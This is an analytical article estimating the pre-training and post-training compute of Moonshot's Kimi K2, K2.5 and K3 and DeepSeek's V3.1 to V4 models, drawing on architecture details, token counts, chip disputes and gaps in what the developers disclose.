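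C = 6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

K2's initial training run used 8 per cent less compute than V3's. Moonshot then trained K2 on another 460 billion tokens to finish it and extend it to longer texts, which added 3 per cent to K2's compute. The report's description of the cluster identifies the chips as Nvidia H800s but doesn't give their number or the GPU-hours.

K2 scored well above DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 on Moonshot's own tests. It scored 75.1 against 68.4 on GPQA Diamond, and 65.8 against 38.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Much of the gap on SWE-bench probably comes from post-training, which trained K2 to use software tools in thousands of simulated settings. Moonshot also made several changes to pre-training that it says help the model learn more from each token.

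### MuonClip

One of these changes is to the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each parameter after a batch of text. Most developers use AdamW, which sets the step for each parameter separately, based on how that parameter's recent corrections have varied. Muon instead works on a whole table of parameters at once. It averages the table's recent corrections, then rescales the result so that every independent direction of change has about the same strength. The benefit is usually explained by the fact that, without this rescaling, a few dominant directions take up most of each update and the model learns rarer patterns slowly.

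The K2 report states that Muon substantially outperforms AdamW for the same compute, model size and data. This claim relies on Moonshot's earlier work with a small model, Moonlight, which estimated that Muon needs about half as much training compute as AdamW to reach the same performance.

Muon caused trouble in larger models, however. The attention scores, which come from multiplying queries with keys, could grow out of control. In a trial with 9 billion active parameters they soon passed 1,000, a level at which training often becomes unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, looks at the largest score in each attention head (one of the parallel copies of the attention calculation in a layer) after every update. If that score, S, exceeds 100, the software in the basic case multiplies both the query parameters and the key parameters of that head by

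√(100 ÷ S)

so that their product drops back to 100. MuonClip is the combination of Muon and QK-Clip. K2's scores ran up against the limit early in training and settled below it after about 30 per cent of the run, and the training error never jumped.

QK-Clip doesn't reduce the compute per token. It made Muon usable for a trillion-parameter model and probably spared Moonshot some failed or repeated runs.

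Some outside evidence supports Muon itself. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of small mixture-of-experts models, found a lower loss (the error in predicting text) with Muon than with AdamW for every model trained both ways. For the baseline model, the difference was 23.6 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Doubling the number of experts, with Muon in both cases, lowered the loss by only 9.2 thousandths. These models were trained on 5 billion tokens, about a three-thousandth of K2's total, so the study supports Moonshot's claim that Muon is better than AdamW but can't confirm a factor of two at K2's scale.

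### Sparsity and rewritten text

Moonshot defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number that process each token. V3 has a sparsity of 32, and K2 has a sparsity of 48. To measure the effect of adding experts, Moonshot trained small models with eight active experts and varied the total. The compute per token stayed the same, but the models with more experts had lower losses. Compared with a model with a sparsity of 48, one with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much training compute to reach a loss of 1.5, one with 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and one with 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

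K2's extra sparsity over V3 is therefore worth about 15 per cent in compute by Moonshot's measure, if a result from runs thousands of times smaller holds at K2's scale. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64, but chose 48 because more experts make the training infrastructure more complicated.

Another change made K2's training slightly less efficient but reduced the compute needed to run it. Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads as V3, although doubling the heads lowered the loss by between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent in its trials. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the extra heads would have raised that compute by 83 per cent.

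Moonshot also had a language model rewrite some of the best training text in different styles. In a trial with an early version of K2, training on the original text ten times led to a SimpleQA score of 23.8 per cent, while training once on each of ten different rewrites led to 28.9 per cent. The parameter rule would give both versions about the same compute. The rule also leaves out the compute used for rewriting, though for K2 Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

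### The $4.6 million figure

In November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning model made by post-training K2. CNBC cited an unnamed source who said training had cost $4.6 million, but said it could not verify the figure. A few days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Moonshot's staff said the number was not official and the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

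Nobody has explained what the $4.6 million covers, but it seems more likely to include K2's pre-training than to cover only the post-training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking. At $2 an hour, it would pay for 2.3 million H800-hours. Pre-training K2 would have taken 2.1 to 2.8 million H800-hours at the usual utilisation of 30 to 40 per cent, at a cost of $4.2 million to $5.6 million. Post-training alone could have cost $4.6 million, but Moonshot would then have used almost nine times as many GPU-hours as MiniMax did for M1's reinforcement learning.

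So the figure is probably the rental price of K2's pre-training run, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3. It could also be someone's estimate from the published parameter and token counts, in which case it adds no new information. Either way, it doesn't improve on the estimate of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and it isn't a reliable guide to how much compute K2 Thinking's additional training used.

That additional training raised the score on AIME 2025, a later edition of the mathematics competition used to test R1, from 49.5 per cent for K2 to 94.5 per cent for K2 Thinking. It also raised the GPQA Diamond score from 75.1 to 84.5 per cent.

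### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had trained K2 on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and images. K2.5's total training compute therefore includes K2's original training. Counting only the additional 15 trillion tokens would give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the total.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, explains that Moonshot resumed from a version of K2 saved near the end of pre-training. It added 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, then about 0.7 trillion tokens of longer material. The architecture of the language model did not change, so

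C = 6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 + 15 + 0.7) × 10^12 ≈ 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

This slightly overstates K2's part, because the saved version had not quite finished training. Moonshot also trained a separate component that turns images into a form the language model can process. That training used another trillion tokens but added very little compute, because the component is small and Moonshot paired it with a much smaller language model for this stage.

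K2.5 therefore took about 1.9 times as much pre-training compute as V3 and slightly more than MiniMax-M1. It scored 96.1 on AIME 2025, up from K2 Thinking's 94.5, and 87.6 on GPQA Diamond, up from 84.5. K2 Thinking's AIME score was already near the maximum. The gain was larger on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, where the score rose from 23.9 to 31.5. Some of the improvement came from K2.5's new post-training. In one stage, Moonshot applied reinforcement learning to image tasks alone, and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, which has no images, rose by 2.1 points.

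### What is new in Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Each expert layer sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, plus two shared experts that process every token. Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3*, confirmed the active count by rebuilding the architecture from the published description, which gave 104.1 billion parameters against 104.2 billion in the full report.

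Sparsity by Moonshot's definition rose only from 48 to 56, but the share of parameters active for each token also rose, from 3.1 to 3.7 per cent. Moonshot's other changes affect how information moves between tokens and between layers.

**Kimi Delta Attention (KDA)** is a form of linear attention, the method that MiniMax used in M1 and gave up in M2. In K3, the fixed-size table that stands in for earlier tokens has 128 by 128 numbers in each head. The simplest linear attention only ever adds to this table, so tokens with similar keys blur together. KDA removes old content before adding new content. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of K3's report and code, breaks the calculation for each token into steps that can be written as follows:

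Forget: S₁ = Diag(α) × S₀

Erase and write: S₂ = S₁ + β × k × (v − S₁ᵀ × k)ᵀ

Read: output = S₂ᵀ × q

S₀ is the table left by the previous token, and q, k and v are the new token's query, key and value. From each token, the model calculates 128 retention rates, α, one for each row of the table. Diag(α) multiplies each row by its own rate, so some rows can hold their contents over a long document while others fade within a few tokens. S₁ᵀ × k is the value the table returns for the new key. KDA writes only the difference between v and that value, scaled by β. This lets a new value replace the old one instead of mixing with it, for example when a program reassigns a variable.

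Moonshot kept full attention in some layers, as MiniMax did in M1. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) confirms from the model's released configuration that 24 of the 93 layers use full attention and the other 69 use KDA.

The main savings come when people use the model on long texts. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that KDA cut memory use by up to 75 per cent and made output up to six times faster at a million tokens in Kimi Linear, a smaller trial model from 2025. K3's pre-training benefited less, as M1's did, because it began with texts of about 8,000 tokens and reached a million only in its last stage.

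Moonshot also made KDA run faster on the same chips. The software processes 16 tokens at a time and has to divide by their accumulated decay. In Kimi Linear, that decay could become so small that the result overflowed the number format, so part of the work couldn't use the chips' fast matrix units. According to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's notes on the report, K3 puts a lower limit of e^−5, or about 0.7 per cent, on each token's retention rate. The result over 16 tokens then stays below e^80, which fits the format. An Nvidia H100's matrix units are about 15 times as fast as its general-purpose ones, so moving the work to them saves chip time without lowering the FLOP count.

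**Attention Residuals** change how information passes from layer to layer. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running sum and the next layer receives that sum. By the ninetieth layer, the contribution of an early layer is only one of many terms. With Attention Residuals, a layer gives each earlier output its own weight:

input to layer l = a₀ × v₀ + a₁ × v₁ + … + aₙ × vₙ

The v terms are earlier outputs, and the weights a add up to one. The model sets these weights by comparing each earlier output with a list of numbers that layer l learned during training. This lets a late layer draw heavily on an early layer's output. Keeping the output of all 93 layers available would require too much traffic between chips, so Moonshot grouped the layers into eight blocks, and each layer applies its weights to the blocks' combined outputs.

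*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the block version improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.25 and has an overhead of 4 per cent when the model's layers are spread over many chips.

### The claim of 2.5 times better efficiency

Moonshot claims in its launch post that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2 (Kimi, 2026). It credits the new architecture and better data and training methods.

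*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes a chart in the technical report that supports this. Moonshot fitted a scaling-law curve for each generation, relating training compute to validation loss (the error on text held back from training). K3's curve reaches K2's loss with 2.5 times fewer FLOP. This is more useful than comparing GPU-hours or prices, because it compares the models at the same loss and counts only arithmetic.

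Validation loss is still not a direct measure of capability. It excludes everything the model gains in post-training, and two architectures with equal loss can differ on particular skills. MiniMax's linear attention had a similar hidden weakness. The loss would also fall if Moonshot's new training data resembled the validation text more closely than K2's did, even if the model were no better at anything else.

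The combined figure also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain other developers could copy. If Attention Residuals contribute a factor of 1.25, then KDA, the experts, the optimizer and the data together contribute the remaining factor of 2. Other developers can study K3's architecture and much of its code, but they can't repeat the comparison without the data.

Even at face value, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain is not unusual for the year between K2 and K3. If the field's efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate used for R1, Moonshot's pre-training improved slightly more slowly than the field as a whole. The comparison is loose because the field's rate includes gains from post-training and Moonshot's figure does not. Still, it suggests that Moonshot's efficiency claim alone is no reason to expect a large unexplained factor for K3.

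### Estimating K3's compute

The launch post gives no token count or GPU-hours, and neither do outside accounts of the 47-page report. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* covers the architecture, training software and reinforcement learning in detail but doesn't mention a total. Rots lists the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and four text lengths used in pre-training, but not the number of tokens. Moonshot seems to have stopped publishing the token count, as Alibaba did.

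The compute estimate can only be a range. With 104.2 billion active parameters, the rule gives 6.25 × 10^11 FLOP per token. As for K2, the table assumes H800 chips running at 30 to 40 per cent utilisation and costing $2 an hour, although Moonshot may have used other chips.

| Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Compared with K2 | H800-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 times | 6.5 to 8.7 million | $13 to $17 million |
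| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.2 times | 13 to 17 million | $26 to $35 million |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10.3 times | 22 to 29 million | $43 to $58 million |

The lowest row is hard to believe, because it would mean that Moonshot trained K3 on half as much data as K2.5, even though K3 has three times as many active parameters. K2.5 was trained on about 31 trillion tokens, MiniMax-M2 on 29 trillion and Qwen3 on 36 trillion. A total of about 30 trillion tokens or more is more plausible for K3, which puts its training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of two. K3 would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens.

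Reinforcement learning adds to this compute, and the amount may no longer be negligible. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. During training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model could carry out tasks.

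That number allows a crude estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter. If each sandbox represented one attempt of 10,000 tokens, the total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute for pre-training on 30 trillion tokens. With 100,000 tokens per attempt, it would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 23 per cent. Even this range is uncertain, because some sandboxes were used only for scoring or evaluation and some training needed no sandbox. By comparison, R1's reinforcement learning probably used less than 1 per cent of V3's compute.

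### A departure from low compute

R1, Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, K2 and K2.5 each used between 3 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 probably used much more. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in the introduction to K3's report that developers of open models have improved reinforcement learning and long reasoning quickly but kept pre-training at roughly the same scale, with most models near a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected this to make open models converge with one another and fall further behind the best closed ones, so it scaled up pre-training as well. K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out earlier in 2026 and has 49 billion.

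Moonshot claims that K3's training was 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2's. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it used 6.2 times as much compute as K2. If Moonshot's claim is also right, reaching K3's loss with K2's methods would have taken about 15 times K2's compute. The extra compute accounts for more of that increase than the efficiency gain does. This holds even at 15 trillion tokens, where K3 would have used 3.1 times K2's compute.

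K3 came close to the leading American models on independent tests, but it used too much compute to be a good example of a Chinese model that achieved a lot with little. An analyst who had assumed that Chinese developers would stay below 10^25 FLOP would have been wrong about K3 because training compute had risen as well as efficiency, whereas the error with R1 came from efficiency alone.

Moonshot may change the architecture again in Kimi K4. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues referred to K4 only as a future model. They expected it to replace the full-attention layers that K3 still uses, because these layers handle long outputs from software tools inefficiently.

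## How much compute did DeepSeek use from V3.1 to V4?

The general-purpose models DeepSeek released between R1 and April 2026, including V3.1 and V3.2, all started from V3's parameters. Further training brought their total training compute to about 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch, and pre-training its larger version took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. That figure is based on parameter and token counts that DeepSeek disclosed, but the company stopped publishing GPU-hours and cost, and outsiders disagree about which chips it used.

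### Six updates to one base model

On its release page for V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) lists V3-0324 in March 2025, R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August, the revision V3.1-Terminus in September, the experimental V3.2-Exp a week later, and V3.2 on 1 December. DeepSeek changed only the post-training for V3-0324 and R1-0528, but also continued the pre-training for V3.1 and V3.2.

The training compute of each release therefore has an inherited part and an added part, which are easy to confuse. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3-0324, but those are V3's figures from three months earlier. All six updates together added at most about 10^24 FLOP, but counting V3's pre-training again for each one would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to DeepSeek's pre-training total for 2025.

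DeepSeek trained V3.1 on a further 630 billion tokens in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion in texts of up to 128,000, according to its model card. The parameter rule puts this at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 per cent of V3's pre-training. That is too low, because the rule ignores most of the arithmetic in attention. Training V3 on texts of 4,096 tokens took about 28 billion FLOP per token beyond the rule's 222 billion. With ordinary attention, this extra grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it reaches about 220 billion at 32,000 tokens and 900 billion at 128,000. If the texts filled those lengths, this further training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

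V3's GPU-hours support the higher figure. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, ordinary pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The V3.1 model card implies that V3's extension to longer texts used about 126 billion tokens. That extension took 119,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times as many per token.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The main change in V3.2 was DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which makes long texts cheaper by having each token look at only some of the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report, describes a small added component, the "lightning indexer", that decides which ones. It gives every earlier token a relevance score:

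score = w₁ × max(0, q₁ · k) + w₂ × max(0, q₂ · k) + …

Here k is a short list of numbers calculated from the earlier token. The q terms are similar lists calculated from the current token, one for each of the indexer's heads, and the w terms weight the heads. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies full attention only to those. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one sixty-fourth of the tokens that ordinary attention would cover. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each score takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and works with 8-bit numbers.

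DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model in two stages. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how the existing attention was distributed across tokens. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens. This second stage took 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the parameter rule, and the indexer's computation on the long training texts could more than double that.

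DSA increased the compute used to train V3.2. It saves compute when people run the model on long texts, and during reinforcement learning, when the model writes long answers. An analyst who lowered the estimate of V3.2's training compute after reading that it was far more efficient than V3.1 would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

The savings seem to have done little harm to quality. DeepSeek gave V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp identical post-training, and they did about equally well on DeepSeek's benchmarks and in ChatbotArena, where users vote between anonymous answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher. That is reassuring because when MiniMax tried to limit attention in M2, the weakness showed up on long texts.

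### A larger share for post-training

DeepSeek reports that V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10 per cent of its pre-training cost. The share was 0.2 per cent for V3 and 5.5 per cent for R1, counting R1's trial model. If the 10 per cent is measured against V3's original pre-training run, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 H800-hours, worth about $530,000 at $2 an hour.

DeepSeek spent the budget first on specialist models, which it trained separately with reinforcement learning in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It used them to generate training examples for the final model, which then went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's gains in reasoning to this spending and reports that performance was still improving as the budget grew.

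As with R1-Zero, a budget of 10 per cent of the cost may mean much less than 10 per cent of the FLOP, because chips run far below their peak speed while a model generates long answers. The last row below is therefore closer to an upper bound than a best guess, unless the budget was well over 10 per cent.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP by the parameter rule | FLOP including attention |
|---|---|---|---|
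| V3: pre-training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| V3.1: longer texts | 0.84 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| V3.2: sparse attention | 0.94 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 | 0.2 to 0.5 × 10^24 |
| V3.2: post-training, at 10 per cent | Not given | 0.3 × 10^24 | 0.4 × 10^24 |

The table leaves out the post-training of the earlier updates, for which DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published any figures.

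In its report, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer total FLOP, and said it would scale up pre-training.

### V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, both open-weight mixture-of-experts models. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its training used 32 trillion tokens. The parameter rule gives

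V4-Pro: C = 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: C = 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Most of V4-Pro's increase in training compute over V3 came from more data. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 2.2 times as many tokens, but the model has only 1.3 times as many active parameters. V4-Flash took a quarter less compute than V3.

V4-Flash also took less compute to pre-train than V3.2's base model, yet it scored higher on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek ran on both. It was worse on some of the mathematics and programming tests, including MATH, where it scored 57.4 against 60.5. On a version of SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, V3.2's base model scored 28.3, V4-Flash 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. DeepSeek attributes the gap between the two V4 models to V4-Pro's larger number of parameters, which gives it more room to store facts. But V4-Pro was also trained with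 more compute, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

V4 reduces the computation needed for attention further than V3.2 did. It alternates between two kinds of layer. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, and an indexer selects the most relevant 1,024 entries in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash. The second merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries, about 8,000 for a million-token text. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 on a million-token text. On short texts it needs about a third more than V3.2, because it has more active parameters.

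V4's more efficient attention reduced the compute used in pre-training, unlike V3.2's. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for the first trillion tokens, introduced sparse attention once the texts reached 64,000 tokens, and kept it from then on. V4-Pro followed the same plan with a longer first stage. At 64,000 tokens, V3's full attention would have needed about twice as much compute per token as the parameter rule gives for the whole V3 model. The rule still omits the compute for V4's own attention, and adding 3 per cent to the estimate for V4-Pro would bring it to the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

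Post-training used additional compute, but DeepSeek doesn't say how much this time. It again trained specialists, but replaced the last stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten of them, much as Alibaba had trained its small Qwen3 models. If post-training still used a tenth as much compute as pre-training, it added about 10^24 FLOP to V4-Pro.

### What made V4 cheaper to train

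DeepSeek switched most of V4's parameters to Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot had used for Kimi K2. Muon evens out the strengths of an update's directions by repeated multiplication. In each round, a direction of strength s gets the new strength

a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

DeepSeek runs eight rounds with values of a, b and c that raise weak directions quickly but don't settle at exactly 1. It then runs two more with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which bring them to 1. V4 doesn't need K2's QK-Clip, because the model rescales its queries and keys before comparing them. V4 is a second very large model trained with Muon. DeepSeek reports faster convergence with Muon but doesn't say by how much, so there is no new measurement of the compute Muon saves.

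Lower-precision arithmetic saves time and money but doesn't change the FLOP count, because an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just as an operation on 16-bit numbers does. DeepSeek already used 8-bit numbers for V3. For V4 it also used 4-bit numbers in post-training, for the experts' parameters and part of the indexer. This doesn't speed up the parameter updates, because the software converts the 4-bit values back to 8 bits before calculating with them. It does speed up writing answers for reinforcement learning, because the chips have less data to move. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers, although future chips could be a third more efficient.

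DeepSeek also addressed the traffic between chips that had kept V3's utilisation low. Its software now divides the experts into small groups and calculates with one group while the data for the next arrives. In DeepSeek's tests, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with a strong version of the software that lacked this overlap. DeepSeek didn't publish a speedup for pre-training.

Some of V4's new features slowed training. DeepSeek widened the path that carries information between layers to four parallel streams, and constrained how they mix so that the signal can't grow out of control. This lengthened the affected stage of training by 6.7 per cent. The training error also jumped several times during the runs. DeepSeek responded by returning to a slightly earlier point in training and choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. Using the older copy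 slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was active. Repeating those stretches took some compute that the token count doesn't include, although DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible.

### No GPU-hours and no cost

Unlike the V3 report, the V4 report has no table of GPU-hours and cost. Its main text also omits the number of chips, the length of the run and the type of chip used for pre-training. The only appendices listed in its table of contents cover authors and evaluation details.

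At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, pre-training V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million H800-hours, or $15.7 million at $2 an hour, and V4-Flash would have taken 2.0 million hours, or $4.0 million. These figures are converted from the FLOP estimates, so they can't be used to check those estimates. DeepSeek's reported hours for V3 did allow such a check, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also found that they roughly matched a prediction from general scaling formulas. Nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat that check for V4 because the company hasn't disclosed the hours or the chip.

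### Which chips?

Asia Times reported that after a US official questioned DeepSeek's account of its chips in 2025, Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The dispute over V4 began in February 2026, before its release, when a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which US export controls bar from China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but declined to explain how the government knew. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that the official also expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

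In April, Huawei said that V4's training had partly used its chips, according to Emirates 24|7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend processors. But the technical report mentions Ascend chips only as a platform on which DeepSeek tested its communication software, alongside Nvidia's.

The accounts from Washington and Huawei could both be true, because training has several stages. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Huawei never specified which stage used its chips, and concludes that they could plausibly have handled much of the post-training. There are technical reasons to doubt that the chips were used for pre-training. DeepSeek trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support directly. The newer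 950 series does, but Cunningham doesn't expect the 950DT, the version closest to Nvidia's GB300 in memory, until late 2026. SemiAnalysis also reported that an earlier attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

However, Chinese chips can support a training run of this size. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham estimates the compute at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro's.

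### The leaked remarks

A transcript of a four-hour meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, circulated online in July 2026. Neither he nor the company had confirmed it when Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quoted it. A later Fortune article (2026) provides some indirect evidence that it is genuine, citing people familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek paused a new round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments.

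According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. He added that DeepSeek needed them less than its larger rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, this remark fits the American account better than the idea that V4 was trained entirely on Huawei hardware, though Liang didn't mention V4's training there.

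Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that the transcript puts DeepSeek's total computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s. At V3's speed per chip, a fleet of that size could have pre-trained V4-Pro in 16 days. DeepSeek could have trained on several times as many tokens, so the fleet's size sets no useful upper limit on V4's compute. The same article reports Liang as saying that DeepSeek can currently work with models of around 10 billion active parameters, which is hard to reconcile with V4-Pro's 49 billion. The 10 billion figure either refers to something narrower or is wrong, so the other numbers deserve some caution too.

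Liang also reportedly said that four Huawei chips are equivalent to one Nvidia chip. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running models but not for training them. For training, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascend chips. He calculates that 50,000 GB300s could complete a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in about five days, while the same number of Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days. The table applies those speeds, and the speed DeepSeek achieved on the H800, to V4-Pro.

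| Chip | Chip-hours to pre-train V4-Pro | FLOP from 8 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.4 million | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia H800 | 7.9 million | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 24 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Even if DeepSeek had published a figure of 8 million chip-hours for V4, that could have meant a run about the size of V3's or one larger than Kimi K3's probably was, depending on the chip. The parameter rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the chip. Its estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP therefore depends on DeepSeek's claim of 33 trillion training tokens, which outsiders can no longer check against the hardware.

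### Releases since V4

At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731, which has the same architecture and size as the April preview. Cunningham reports that its improvement over that preview came from additional post-training, and that DeepSeek says it clearly beats the preview of V4-Pro on several programming and agent tests. Its pre-training compute is still 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro on 13 August.

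V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, has 552 billion parameters, a new architecture and the ability to process images, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). The article also reports DeepSeek's claim that the model beats Kimi K3 on several tests, but gives no active-parameter or token count. If V4.1-Flash activates between 3 and 4.6 per cent of its parameters, as the two V4 models do, and DeepSeek again used 32 trillion tokens, pre-training took between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both assumptions could easily be wrong for a new architecture.

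The latest model on DeepSeek's release list is V4.1-Flash-1017, an update from 17 October. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that DeepSeek promised better benchmark results and shorter outputs. Shorter outputs make the model cheaper to run but aren't evidence of how much compute DeepSeek used to train it.

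## What do the published training figures leave out?

Chinese developers still describe in detail how they build their models, but most now publish less about how much compute they use. The table grades six releases on what their developers made public. The Qwen3 row refers to the flagship model.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Chip type | Post-training compute | Research compute |
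|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

MiniMax published the chip time for M1's reinforcement learning but not for its pre-training. The company's research spending is public only as a company-wide total.

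DeepSeek published five of the six items for V3 and two for V4, while Moonshot published three for K2 and one for K3. Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet, noted that Moonshot had not disclosed the number or type of chips used for Kimi K3's main pre-training run. It guessed that Moonshot had thousands of chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* recorded that the active-parameter count was also missing at first, and outsiders waited about ten days for the weights. Assuming in the meantime that K3 activated the same share of its parameters as K2 would have given an estimate of 88 billion active parameters, 16 per cent too low.

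Moonshot was much more open about its engineering. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists public code for K3's attention calculations, the traffic between its experts and the sandboxes in which it was trained on tasks. A competitor can learn a lot from this code about building a similar model, but it doesn't show how long Moonshot trained K3.

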